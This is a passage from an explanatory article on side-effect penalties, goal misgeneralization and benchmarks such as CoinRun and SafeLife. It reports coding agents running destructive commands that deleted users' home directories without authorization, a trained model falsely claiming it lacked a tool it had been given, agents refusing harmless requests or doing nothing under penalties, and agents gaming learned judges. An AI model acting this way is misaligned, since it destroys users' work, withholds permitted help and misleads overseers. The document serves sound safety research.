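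| Command | What it does | Penalty if the rule is "avoid `rm`" | Penalty if the rule is "avoid losing wanted work" |
|---|---|---|---|
| `rm scratch.tmp` | Deletes a temporary file the agent made | 10 | 0 |
| `rm thesis.txt` | Deletes the only copy of Ana's thesis | 10 | 10 |
| `cp blank.txt thesis.txt` | Replaces the thesis with an empty file | 0 | 10 |

An agent that avoids `rm` leaves its temporary files undeleted but can still overwrite the thesis. The command word is easy to detect, like redness in a photograph, but to recognize a loss, the agent has to know what is on the disk. The third command is harmless if `thesis.txt` doesn't exist yet, and the second does little damage if Ana has a backup.

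### The same command with a different target

Coding agents have deleted people's home directories, which contain most of a user's files, with commands that would have been ordinary cleanup if aimed elsewhere. Willison (2025) quotes the command with which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted most of a user's Mac:

`rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`

The first three targets look like folders from a software project. The last two characters stand for the home directory.

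In July 2026, users reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had deleted their files while running in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, said this happened mostly when Codex had full access to the computer and no sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what commands can reach (quoted in Willison, 2026). He explained that the model had tried to set up a temporary directory by redefining `$HOME`, which normally holds the home directory's location, and had then deleted the real home directory by mistake. The same command to delete `$HOME` can therefore remove a few temporary files or a user's entire home directory, depending on the variable's value.

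A document can also contain a destructive command that does no harm until something runs it. *Data as Code* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a Windows user who asked Codex to audit the records of earlier sessions, a request that did not suggest deleting anything. One record contained Codex's own safety instructions, which included a destructive command. Bash, the program that executes commands, ran the record as code and deleted the user's home directory.

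Deleting a file is sometimes part of an ordinary edit. According to OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, users reported that the model sometimes deleted and re-created a file when it couldn't apply a change directly. The user gets the right file if the agent finishes, but can be left with no file if the agent is interrupted after the deletion. A penalty that compares only the files before and after a completed task would miss this risk.

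### Rewarding an agent for keeping a user's edits

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits a user had made during the task. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model if it didn't revert them. It also added instructions to the command-line version of Codex so that the model would clarify such conflicts with the user before continuing.

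Because this reward depends on whether the edits survive, avoiding `rm` isn't enough to earn it. But more than one rule still fits the reward. The model could have learned to keep anything a person wants, or to keep only changes made during its own session. Only the first rule protects Ana's thesis if she last edited it in the spring.

To measure the effect, OpenAI developed a new test of whether a model preserves users' changes and avoids destructive actions. OwnYourAI lists the scores as 0.66 for GPT-5-Codex, 0.70 for GPT-5.1-Codex, 0.75 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 0.76 for GPT-5.2-Codex and 0.88 for GPT-5.3-Codex. The failure rate halved between the last two models, but they differ in more than this training, so the scores can't show how much of the improvement it caused.

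OpenAI doesn't say in its description of the test whether any commands, tools or settings were new to the model. *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, a commentary on the release, notes that 12% of cases still failed and that a handful of commands are involved in practice. If the test also centers on a few commands, a model could do well on it by avoiding those commands.

The July deletions involved a later model and, in Sottiaux's account, a mistaken target rather than a conflicting edit. They don't show that the training failed at its purpose, because it wasn't designed to prevent this kind of loss. Mediafax's *OpenAI confirmă că GPT-5.6 a șters fișiere fără autorizare* reports that GPT-5.6 showed more "severity level 3" behavior than GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's simulated tests. This category includes deleting data without approval, but also disabling monitoring systems and sending sensitive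 information to unauthorized services, so we can't tell from the increase whether deletions became more common.

OpenAI responded with several measures, including further reinforcement learning against destructive behavior, according to 0dev's *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026) adds that Codex now verifies the target of a deletion command before running it. This should help with the confusion over `$HOME`, but a check that covers only deletions wouldn't stop an agent from copying an empty file over Ana's thesis.

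### Learning from bad examples

It is easier to tell what an agent has learned if the test uses unfamiliar tools. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, built such a test for language models with up to 4 billion parameters. They gave every tool one of four labels:

- **Pure.** The tool calculates something without touching any stored data.
- **Read.** It looks at data without changing them.
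- **Write.** It makes a change that somebody can correct later.
- **Destructive.** It makes a change that nobody can take back.

The labels depend on an action's consequences. Sending an email, for example, counts as destructive because the recipients will have read it. The agent has to propose any destructive action and wait for the user to confirm it before going ahead. A program can replay the agent's actions and use the labels to find violations, without a person or another model to judge them.

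The training tasks used 18 office tools for contacts, email, a calendar and a task list. One set of test tasks used an online shop with 17 new tools, where the destructive actions were placing an order, canceling one and requesting a refund.

Kovalenko and Redchych first trained the models on correct examples. In 498 office tasks, unconfirmed destructive calls by their main model, Qwen3-4B, fell from 94 to none after training. In 547 shop tasks, however, they rose from 7 to 37, or to 24 with a cleaner version of the training data. The original model usually asked before it spent the user's money, while the trained ones paid without asking in 13 to 19 of 28 purchase tasks. Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that the models had learned to associate asking with the names of the office tools.

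They then continued training with pairs of actions that started from the same point in a conversation, one good and one bad. In some pairs, the bad action was a destructive call made where the good action asked for confirmation. Other pairs covered mistakes such as repeating a write or making unnecessary calls. One method, unlikelihood training, lowers the probability of the bad action's tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its loss for each token is

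−log(1 − p)

where p is the probability the model gives that token. The loss is 2.3 if p is 90% and 0.01 if p is 1%. It applies from the first token at which the bad action differs from the good one. Nothing in the formula refers to what the action would do.

A second method, negative preference optimization (NPO), limits how far training can lower the bad action's probability. A third, direct preference optimization (DPO), increases the probability of the good action relative to the bad one. The comparison model trained for the same number of extra steps on correct examples only.

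| Extra training | Success on familiar office tasks | Success on harder office tasks | Success in the shop | Unconfirmed destructive calls in the shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct examples only | 99.4% | 81.3% | 83.7% | 24 |
| Unlikelihood | 99.0% | 77.8% | 62.9% | 16 |
| NPO | 99.0% | 77.4% | 71.3% | 16 |
| DPO | 99.4% | 78.7% | 67.1% | 5 |

All three methods reduced unconfirmed destructive calls, and DPO reduced them most. The reduction wasn't always reliable, because a second run of NPO made 53 such calls. None of the methods raised success on the harder office tasks, and success in the shop fell by 12 to 21 percentage points.

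Success fell most when a correct action resembled a bad example. One group of bad examples discouraged handling items one at a time when a single call could handle them all. After unlikelihood training, success at adding several items to a shopping cart fell from 96% to 30%. An agent that refuses to delete its own temporary files would make the same kind of error.

Kovalenko and Redchych also tried to make the agent ask for confirmation based on a tool's effect. They wrote the effect into each tool's description, and gave the office tools different names in a third of the office examples. In the shop, the share of purchases that followed a confirmation rose from 32% to 50%. But unconfirmed destructive calls fell only from 24 to 19, and the improvement was not statistically significant. They think two alternative sets of names were too few.

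The habit did not transfer in any of the three model families tested. The four original models made between 1 and 7 unconfirmed destructive calls in the shop, and the versions trained on correct examples made between 6 and 64. Larger models may generalize better, but the study doesn't include any.

### Penalties that a program can check

Another option is to have a program check each action as the agent takes it. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) penalizes every action that breaks a fixed rule and separately rewards the agent for completing the task. The program receives both the action and the state of the computer just before it, so a rule can in principle detect that `cp` is about to replace an existing file.

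In Li and Shi's method, the model attempts the same task several times and learns from how each attempt compares with the average. Suppose four attempts all fail, and one of them also deletes the user's folder. If the model is rewarded only for success, all four score 0 and it learns nothing. If the deletion carries a penalty of 1, the average is −0.25. The destructive attempt is then 0.75 below average and the others are 0.25 above it, so the model learns to avoid the deletion even though it can't yet do the task. Li and Shi's method is more precise than this example because it applies the penalty to the destructive action instead of the whole attempt.

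Li and Shi tested the method with a 4-billion-parameter model on TerminalBench, a set of tasks in which an agent runs real commands in isolated environments. The penalized actions included `rm -rf` and dropping a database. Over five runs, the penalty reduced violations from 3.71 to 0.66 per attempt, while productive actions rose from about 4 to about 13. The model completed only 10% of the tasks with the penalty and 12% without it, and they acknowledge that the method needs testing on a more capable model. The violation count covers only harm that the rules can detect, so it doesn't show whether the model stopped destroying data in other ways.

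Li and Shi advise against replacing the rules with a learned judge, because it "simply moves the gaming problem into the judge itself". An agent trained on a judge's ratings may find harmful actions that the judge rates highly, much as the policies in Tien and colleagues' study exploited learned rewards.

Li and Shi compared fixed rules with a judge that was the same model as the agent, using simulated customer-service tasks. The judge caught every violation, and 94% of the actions it flagged were violations. Training with its verdicts left 0.94 violations per attempt, compared with 0.38 for the fixed rules. Li and Shi attribute this to the 6% of flags that were wrong. The agent had learned too little to be fooling the judge. The advantage of the rules is also uncertain, because there were only three runs and their results varied widely.

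A judge of this kind would protect Ana's thesis poorly. Li and Shi found that, even when given the rules, it could barely detect violations that depend on earlier steps, such as overwriting a file without first reading it.

A fixed rule is still a proxy for what Ana wants. Suppose the rule penalizes any action that destroys the only copy of a file the agent didn't create. It correctly handles all three commands in Ana's folder. But it also penalizes clearing a cache that another program left behind, and it doesn't penalize deleting a report the agent wrote for Ana yesterday. Recording who owns each file, as in the household rules, would protect the report but wouldn't show which of her own files Ana no longer needs.

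Li and Shi reached a similar limit in simulated airline customer service. Their rules could determine whether a booking change was permitted, but not which of the permitted changes the customer wanted. A rule that could determine this would amount to a description of the task itself.

### Refusing harmless requests

A penalty can also teach an agent to do nothing, since an agent that attempts nothing makes no errors. When Li and Shi trained a model to prove theorems using only a penalty for errors, its success rate fell to about zero in all three runs. In the airline tasks, general rules such as "confirm before calling" also led the agent to stop making the risky calls altogether.

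When an agent refuses a harmless request, the user notices the false alarm, but Ana wouldn't notice one if her robot walked around a sponge. Researchers can also write requests they know are harmless and count the refusals. An early test of this kind, Röttger and colleagues' XSTest, contains safe requests that resemble unsafe ones, such as how to "kill" a Python process.

Kovalenko and Redchych found a comparable error in agents that use tools. Some of their training data came from public conversation datasets, which included many replies like "I don't have access to tools that can do that". They tested the trained model on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark that measures whether models call the right tool. On 400 simple requests that each needed a call, the original model always made one. The trained model answered 374 of them without a call, and 255 of those answers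 included a false statement that it lacked the tool it had been given.

In this case, the model had learned to refuse requests that were phrased as asking for a computation. The wording wasn't alarming, and the refusals had nothing to do with safety. The model's 99.4% success rate on familiar office tasks didn't reveal the problem, because those tasks either needed a tool or were plainly unrelated to the tools on offer.

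The benchmark also includes 240 requests that none of the offered tools can serve, so the model should decline to make a call.

| Training data | Wrongly made no call (of 400) | Rightly made no call (of 240) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0 | 213 |
| With the public refusals | 374 | 230 |
| Public refusals removed | 0 | 180 |
| Refusals removed, near-miss examples added | 0 | 215 |

Removing the refusals ended the false alarms, but the model became more likely to use tools that didn't fit. For example, when asked for an external rate of return, it called a tool that computes the internal rate. Using refusals as bad examples made this worse. A version whose only bad examples were refusals correctly declined just 36% of the 240 requests.

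The near-miss examples worked better. Kovalenko and Redchych made them by taking ordinary requests and replacing the tools with others on a similar topic that couldn't do the job. The model then declined about as often as the original model when it should, without refusing the simple requests. But in the shop, its unconfirmed destructive calls rose from 24 to 64. Kovalenko and Redchych suggest that getting better at choosing between calling a tool and declining made it less likely to ask first.

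A test for data destruction needs deletions that the agent ought to carry out, such as removing `scratch.tmp`. Otherwise, an agent could get a perfect score by refusing every deletion.

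## Testing penalties on new object types and generated levels

Like the tests for Ana's file-tidying agent, the tests for her household robot need to include both changes it ought to make and changes it ought to avoid. Developers usually test a learned model on held-out data, which are unseen examples of the same kind as its training data. A penalty can score well on such a test even if it tracks the wrong property.

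Suppose Ana minds only when the robot moves fragile things, but the robot has learned a penalty for moving red things. Its developers test the penalty on 1,000 objects.

| Objects | Number | Result for a penalty on red things |
|---|---|---|
| Fragile and red | 450 | right |
| Fragile, not red | 50 | miss |
| Red, not fragile | 50 | false alarm |
| Neither | 450 | right |

The penalty is 90% accurate, but it is wrong about every object whose color and fragility don't match. It would be 100% accurate on a test set that, like Ana's first three answers, included no such objects.

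A second penalty does track fragility but misclassifies a random tenth of all objects, perhaps because of poor light. It is also 90% accurate, and on average it also misses 50 of the 500 fragile objects. The two penalties look the same in this test, but in a house where all the glassware is clear, the first misses every glass while the second still misses about a tenth.

### Eight cells instead of one score

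A better test sorts objects by whether they have the target property, whether they have the spurious feature, and whether their type appeared in training. Suppose the training data included cups but no bowls. The table gives an example of each of the eight combinations, along with the output of two wrong penalties.

| Object | Type in training? | Right penalty | Penalty on red things | Penalty on cups |
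|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red glass cup | yes | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Clear glass cup | yes | 10 | 0 (miss) | 10 |
| Red plastic cup | yes | 0 | 10 (false alarm) | 10 (false alarm) |
| Clear plastic cup | yes | 0 | 0 | 10 (false alarm) |
| Red glass bowl | no | 10 | 10 | 0 (miss) |
| Clear glass bowl | no | 10 | 0 (miss) | 0 (miss) |
| Red plastic bowl | no | 0 | 10 (false alarm) | 0 |
| Clear plastic bowl | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |

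Each wrong penalty is correct in four of the eight cells, so they all have the same overall accuracy, but the pattern of errors shows which shortcut the robot has learned. If the errors depend on color among both cups and bowls, the robot has learned to penalize red things. If the false alarms are all cups and the misses are all bowls, it has learned to penalize an object type.

Errors on fragile objects are always misses, and errors on sturdy ones are false alarms. The developers should therefore report four miss rates and four false-alarm rates. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) use a similar breakdown for a model that detects toxic comments. They divide the comments into 16 cells, by two labels and eight demographic groups, and report accuracy in the worst cell.

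The other attributes can also confound the test. If every glass object in the test belonged to Ana and every plastic one belonged to nobody, a penalty on owned things would make no errors. Crossing all four attributes with known and unknown types takes 2^5 = 32 cells. A smaller design keeps the eight cells and assigns owners and shelves at random within each one.

The design also assumes that the developers know why Ana objects. If they label the objects by fragility but she minds people handling her belongings, a penalty on fragile things will pass the test and still be wrong. Ana therefore has to judge at least a few objects from every cell herself. Once her answers confirm that fragility is the reason, other people can label the rest.

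### How many objects each cell needs

Suppose the penalty makes no misses among the n fragile objects in a cell. If its true miss rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 30 objects the bound is 9.5%, so a penalty with a perfect result could still miss almost one fragile object in ten. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 objects.

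| Fragile objects tested | Upper bound after no misses | Upper bound after one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 86% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

If one miss occurs, a bound of 1% requires testing 473 objects. The developers should choose the number of objects in advance, because the bound is invalid if they keep adding objects until the result looks good.

Filling the cells by picking objects at random takes many objects. In the test set of 1,000, only 5% of the objects were fragile and not red, so finding 30 of them would take about 600 random objects and finding 299 would take almost 6,000. Collecting objects for each cell on purpose takes far fewer. Testing 299 objects in each of the four fragile cells requires 1,196 objects. If false alarms matter less, testing 30 objects in each of the other four cells adds only 120.

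These bounds assume that the objects are independent draws from the population the developers want to draw conclusions about. Thirty photographs of one wine glass count as one glass. Testing 299 bowls can show that the penalty works for bowls, but bowls are only one type. To learn how often the penalty fails on new types, the developers have to count types. If the penalty works on all of three held-out types, the upper bound on the share of types for which it fails is 63%. Lowering that bound to 9.5% requires the penalty to work on all of 30 held-out types, each with enough objects to tell whether it works.

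### What the robot does with the penalty

A penalty with low error rates in every cell can still fail, because the robot will favor plans whose side effects the penalty misses. Tien and colleagues' learned rewards ranked more than 90% of new pairs correctly, but the policies trained on them failed.

Planning magnifies a penalty's misses. Suppose the robot can choose among 20 equally short routes, each blocked by a different fragile object, or take a safe route that is five steps longer. If the penalty misses each object independently with a probability of 1%, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18%. When it does, the robot takes the unpenalized route and moves the object. With a miss rate of 9.5%, the chance rises to 86%.

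The final test should therefore put objects from all eight cells in the robot's way and record which ones it moves. Varying the length of the detour shows how large the penalty is in practice. If the robot goes around a glass when the detour adds four steps but not when it adds six, its penalty for moving the glass is between four and six steps. A test with only two-step detours couldn't distinguish that penalty from the correct penalty of 10.

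Developers should also report how often the robot finishes its task and how many steps it takes, since a robot that never moves causes no side effects. To interpret the results, it helps to also test a robot with no penalty, to measure how much harm occurs without one, and a robot with the true penalty, to measure how much of that harm is avoidable.

### CoinRun

To test agents in many situations, researchers often use procedurally generated levels, which a program assembles from random numbers. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game CoinRun for this purpose. A character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to a coin at the far right. The program can produce as many levels as the researchers want.

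The coin's fixed position made CoinRun a good test of what agents learn to pursue. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, with a reward of 10 given only for reaching the coin. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

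Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. The agent remains capable in the new situation but acts as if it had a different goal from the one its reward specified. They distinguish this from a capability failure, in which the agent gets stuck or dies. A household robot with the wrong penalty would misgeneralize its goal by steering skillfully around red sponges.

The reward in CoinRun was correct, so a policy trained on a correct penalty could fail in the same way. If developers train the policy only in kitchens where all the glassware is on the left shelf, it could learn to avoid the shelf instead of the glassware. Testing the penalty alone wouldn't reveal this.

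Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a program that only moved right, with random jumps and drops. The trained agent was mostly bumping into coins on its way to the right-hand wall. Ana's robot could get a similar score by leaving some glasses alone only because they happen to be out of its way.

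A maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues is closer to the case of color and fragility. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then put it in mazes with a red line and a yellow gem. The agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding runs in which it had to pass through the line to reach the gem. It had generalized by color instead of shape, although the training reward fit both.

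### Probing a trained penalty

Developers can also examine a penalty by changing one attribute of an object and seeing how the output changes, as in the earlier example of making the vase clear or plastic. Ana has patience for only a few questions, but a program can evaluate the penalty as often as needed. With four yes/no attributes, 16 evaluations reveal the whole rule, including "or" rules that a single change to the vase would miss. With 20 attributes, it takes about a million evaluations, which a computer can still do quickly if the input is a list of attributes, but image inputs require a separate picture for every combination.

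Ravuru and Srivastava work out a procedure for text classifiers that could carry over to penalties. A language model first suggests surface patterns that might act as shortcuts, such as the presence of the word "never", and writes a small program to detect each one. The researchers keep the patterns that go along with a particular label in the training data. They then test whether the trained classifier relies on them:

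1. They take examples in which the pattern is present but the label it usually accompanies is wrong, and check whether the classifier predicts that label more often than it does without the pattern.
2. A language model edits the text to remove the pattern but keep the meaning. A program checks that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning.
3. They measure how much the edit lowers the classifier's probability for the suspicious label.

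For the kitchen robot, the first step would be to compare the penalties for red and clear plastic objects. The second and third would be to recolor red objects in their pictures and average the drop in penalty.

Correlations in the training data aren't enough to show which patterns a model relies on. The researchers trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, both to judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Of ten patterns that correlated with a label in the data, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. When a text contains several suspicious patterns, the procedure's edit normally removes them together, so the change in output may not be due to any one of them.

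Langosco and colleagues used a simpler version of this probe on CoinRun. Their agent has an actor that chooses moves and a critic that predicts future reward. They gave the critic 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. It predicted much more reward at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage.

The researchers also made saliency maps, which highlight the pixels where a tiny change would most affect the critic's output. The maps highlighted the wall at the end of the level at least as strongly as the coin. But it was hard to tell whether a highlighted object raised or lowered the output. Buzzsaws, which are dangerous, sometimes appeared to raise it. The researchers concluded from the maps only that the wall seemed more important than the coin, and that the coin might still matter somewhat. The comparison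 with and without a coin gave a clearer answer.

Saliency maps have two further problems for a penalty like Ana's. Suppose the penalty is 10 for anything clearly red and 0 otherwise. Recoloring a whole bright red vase would remove the penalty, but a tiny change to the vase doesn't affect the output, so the map is blank. A map also shows only which pixels matter, not which of their properties matter. That can distinguish the wall from the coin because they are in different places, but a vase's color and fragility share a location, so a map that highlights the vase is consistent with a penalty on either property.

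Even a thorough probe of one part of an agent may not predict what the agent does. In another test, Langosco and colleagues let the character pass through the wall at the end of the level. The critic had learned to value the wall, and its prediction was highest just before the wall, so an agent that followed the critic would have stopped there. But the actor had learned to move right, and the agent went through the wall and kept moving right all 114 times that it reached the wall.

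### Why more levels may not help

The CoinRun agents had trained on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the end. A million more levels from the same program would have been equally consistent with the goal "go right". When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels (about 2,000), the agents became much better at going to the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that placing the coin anywhere in the last 20% of each level also produced agents that could find it elsewhere.

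The same applies to a program that generates kitchens. If it makes every glass object red and every other object some other color, even a million kitchens will never separate "red" from "fragile", however much the rooms differ in layout, lighting and number of objects. Cho and colleagues' generated environments had a similar limit because each color always had the same meaning. Before generating more levels, developers can count how many objects fall into each of the eight cells, since an empty cell will stay empty until they change the program.

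In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call a level "distinguishing" if an agent that pursues the wrong goal can do badly in it. They built three small maze games and varied the share of distinguishing levels in training. With ordinary training on randomly generated levels, agents pursued the wrong goal until this share reached about 10% in two of the games and 1% in the third.

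Their explanation is that ordinary training maximizes the average reward. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and 1% of levels are distinguishing, an agent that fails all of them loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that gets within 0.01 of the best possible average can therefore produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal. A side-effect penalty has the same problem if only one fragile object in a hundred is clear.

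The proposed remedy is to train more on levels where the agent has high regret, which is the difference between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the agent gets:

regret = best possible reward − agent's reward

An agent that always goes to the corner has no regret in a maze with the cheese in that corner, but high regret when the cheese is elsewhere. A program that selects mazes for high regret will therefore keep choosing ones with the cheese elsewhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if an agent's worst-case regret is within a small margin of the lowest possible, the agent can't lose more than that margin on any mix of levels the program can generate.

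In practice, the regret-based methods usually needed far fewer distinguishing levels than ordinary training. When a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in one corner, all of them worked with 1% distinguishing levels, where ordinary training failed. The most flexible method also edits levels to produce similar ones. Given the exact best reward for each level, it worked in all three games with as few as one distinguishing level in 100,000. When it had to estimate the best reward from the agent's own attempts, it did worse than ordinary training in the most complicated game. With no distinguishing levels, it could succeed only if its edits created some.

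This is difficult to apply to a learned penalty because regret depends on the true reward. If the robot calculated regret with its own penalty on red things, it would calculate zero regret for breaking a clear glass. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume a reliable reward in the distinguishing levels. In the kitchen, this means someone has to say what Ana would mind in those levels, and the method needs those answers to look for informative scenes.

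Armstrong and colleagues took another approach that needs almost no new answers from people. Their agent explored 50 levels with the coin moved, without any reward. An algorithm called ACE compared images from these levels with those from training and produced two candidate rewards, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand side. The agent could then either maximize the average of the two rewards or ask a person to choose between two images.

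| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right with random jumps | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both rewards | 65.42% |
| ACE, after one answer from a person | 71.70% |

This is a clear improvement, but the agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. Unlike the agent with ordinary training, it had also practiced on levels with the coin moved. ACE is proprietary, so other researchers can't easily check how it arrives at its candidates. In Ana's kitchen, the robot would similarly notice that the penalties based on "red" and "fragile" differ for a sponge and a wine glass, then ask her which one she minds it moving. Until she answers, averaging the two penalties would give each object a penalty of 5.

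Researchers may eventually be able to use an agent's training to predict what it will pursue in unfamiliar environments. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies this with more than 100 training procedures, testing the agents from each in over 250 such environments.

### SafeLife

CoinRun tests whether an agent pursues the right goal. SafeLife, which Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) describe in *SafeLife 1.0*, is a benchmark made specifically for side effects. It uses a grid whose cells follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life. An empty cell comes to life if exactly three of its eight neighbors are alive, and a living cell dies if it has fewer than two or more than three living neighbors. Small changes can therefore spread across the board.

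The agent can move and can add or remove cells next to it. It earns three points for each living cell it adds to a blue goal area, or one point for each red cell it removes. Nearby green patterns don't affect its reward, but many are fragile, and the agent can destroy them by walking through them. Some levels also contain devices that keep producing yellow cells at random, so yellow patterns grow back after a disturbance. The agents train on generated levels, and each type of task has 100 fixed levels for testing.

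The side-effect score compares the board after the agent has finished with the board as it would have been if the agent had done nothing. Because some patterns keep changing, SafeLife lets both boards run for another 1,000 steps and records how often each square contains a green cell. It then calculates the earth mover's distance between the two records, which is the least total cost of turning one into the other by moving cells. The cost of moving a cell by a distance of x squares is

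tanh(x / 5)

This is 0.20 for one square and 0.76 for five, and it approaches 1 for long distances. Creating or destroying a cell costs 1.

Wainwright and Eckersley trained agents with a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state, excluding goals and the agent itself. The table shows results for removing red patterns, with performance as a share of possible points and side effects as a share of the maximum.

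| Weight of the penalty | Performance, static levels | Side effects on green, static levels | Performance, levels with yellow cells | Side effects on green, levels with yellow cells | Side effects on yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

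In static levels, a larger penalty reduced damage to the green patterns but made the agent worse at its task. In levels with yellow cells, a penalty weight of 0.5 led agents to destroy the yellow patterns, because newly grown cells counted as changes from the starting state. At 1.5, the agents did almost none of the task, but they would have looked the safest on the side-effect score alone because they caused almost no side effects on green patterns.

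Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) did considerably better with attainable utility preservation in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. They used only one auxiliary reward function, which they made by training a network to compress images of the board into one number, without any information about green cells. The table shows side effects as a share of those caused by the same kind of agent without a penalty.

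| Task | Remaining side effects |
|---|---|
| Create patterns, few green cells | 27.8% |
| Create patterns, more green cells | 63% |
| Create patterns, with random yellow cells | 39% |
| Remove red patterns | about 75% |

With random yellow cells, the agent also earned 11% more reward than without the penalty, while an agent with the simple penalty usually earned none. In the static removal task, the simple penalty prevented more side effects.

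These four results come from the levels the agents trained on, usually eight at a time. Turner and colleagues also varied the number of levels for the first task, up to a new level in every episode. Side effects tended to increase with the number of levels, but even the worst version of their method caused fewer than an agent with no penalty did.

Researchers have mostly used SafeLife to test designed penalties like these. Nobody tells the agent which patterns matter, so it has no human judgments from which to learn a shortcut. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) comes closer to a learned penalty, but the signal it trains on comes from a program rather than from people. It trains a separate safety agent on an impact signal that SafeLife provides at each step, then tests on levels not used in training.

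Wainwright and Eckersley warn developers to use the SafeLife side-effect score only for testing, and not to train with a penalty that singles out cells of one color, because an agent could then learn just to leave green cells alone. Color also complicates tests of learned penalties in SafeLife. In the levels that contrast green and yellow patterns, the green ones are fragile and the yellow ones grow back. A penalty learned from people's judgments of these levels could track either "green" or "hard to undo", and testing it on new levels of the same kind would not reveal which. To separate the two, a test would need green patterns that grow back and yellow ones that don't. It would also need a different score, because the present one counts only damage to green cells.

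### Held-out object types in recent benchmarks

No benchmark yet appears to take a side-effect penalty learned from human judgments and test it on object types kept out of training. Ngui and colleagues' scene with a harmless cup beside a laptop separates two objects, but both were in the training data. Several studies from 2026 cover parts of the problem.

*DOCK* (2026) tests a learned cost on held-out object types, but the cost measures task progress rather than side effects. The tests included ten tasks with new objects in new kitchens and nine in which the object types were also new. In one of two test conditions, the correlation measuring how well the costs ranked candidate plans was 0.70 to 0.84 for the new objects and 0.64 to 0.74 for the new types. The best learned cost solved six of the nine tasks with new types, twice as many as a comparison method that used the same image features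 without further training. In the other condition, where the visible robot interfered with the cost, the learned costs solved only one to three tasks in each set. A similar test for side effects would measure whether the robot leaves an unfamiliar kind of object alone for the right reason.

In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) train a single safety filter that takes its constraint from a sentence, such as an instruction to avoid certain objects. They report partial transfer to constraints that were not in the training data. They also test for false alarms by checking whether the filter enforces only the constraint it was given. Because a person states the constraint, the filter doesn't have to infer which property matters.

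*A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (2026) comes closer to addressing that question. Its model selects which of 93 written safety rules apply to a robot's task in an unfamiliar scene. The test covers 150 combinations of task and scene and counts both missed rules (recall) and unnecessary ones (precision). The model did better than a method that looked up rules by similarity of meaning, but its recall was still limited.

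Two other benchmarks judge a robot's behavior against written rules. *MANIGUARD* (2026) has 200 household tasks, such as taking a dish from a crowded table without knocking anything over, and changes four aspects of each scene, including where the objects are. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) chooses three to seven rules for each task based on templates and tags for the objects' properties. It also allows for changes that a task requires, such as tilting a bottle a long way to put it into a wine rack.

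Researchers could adapt benchmarks like these to learned penalties. The robot would not see the written rules, only approvals and disapprovals generated from them for some types of object. The property tags could then help sort the remaining types into the eight cells, and the hidden rules would provide the correct answers.
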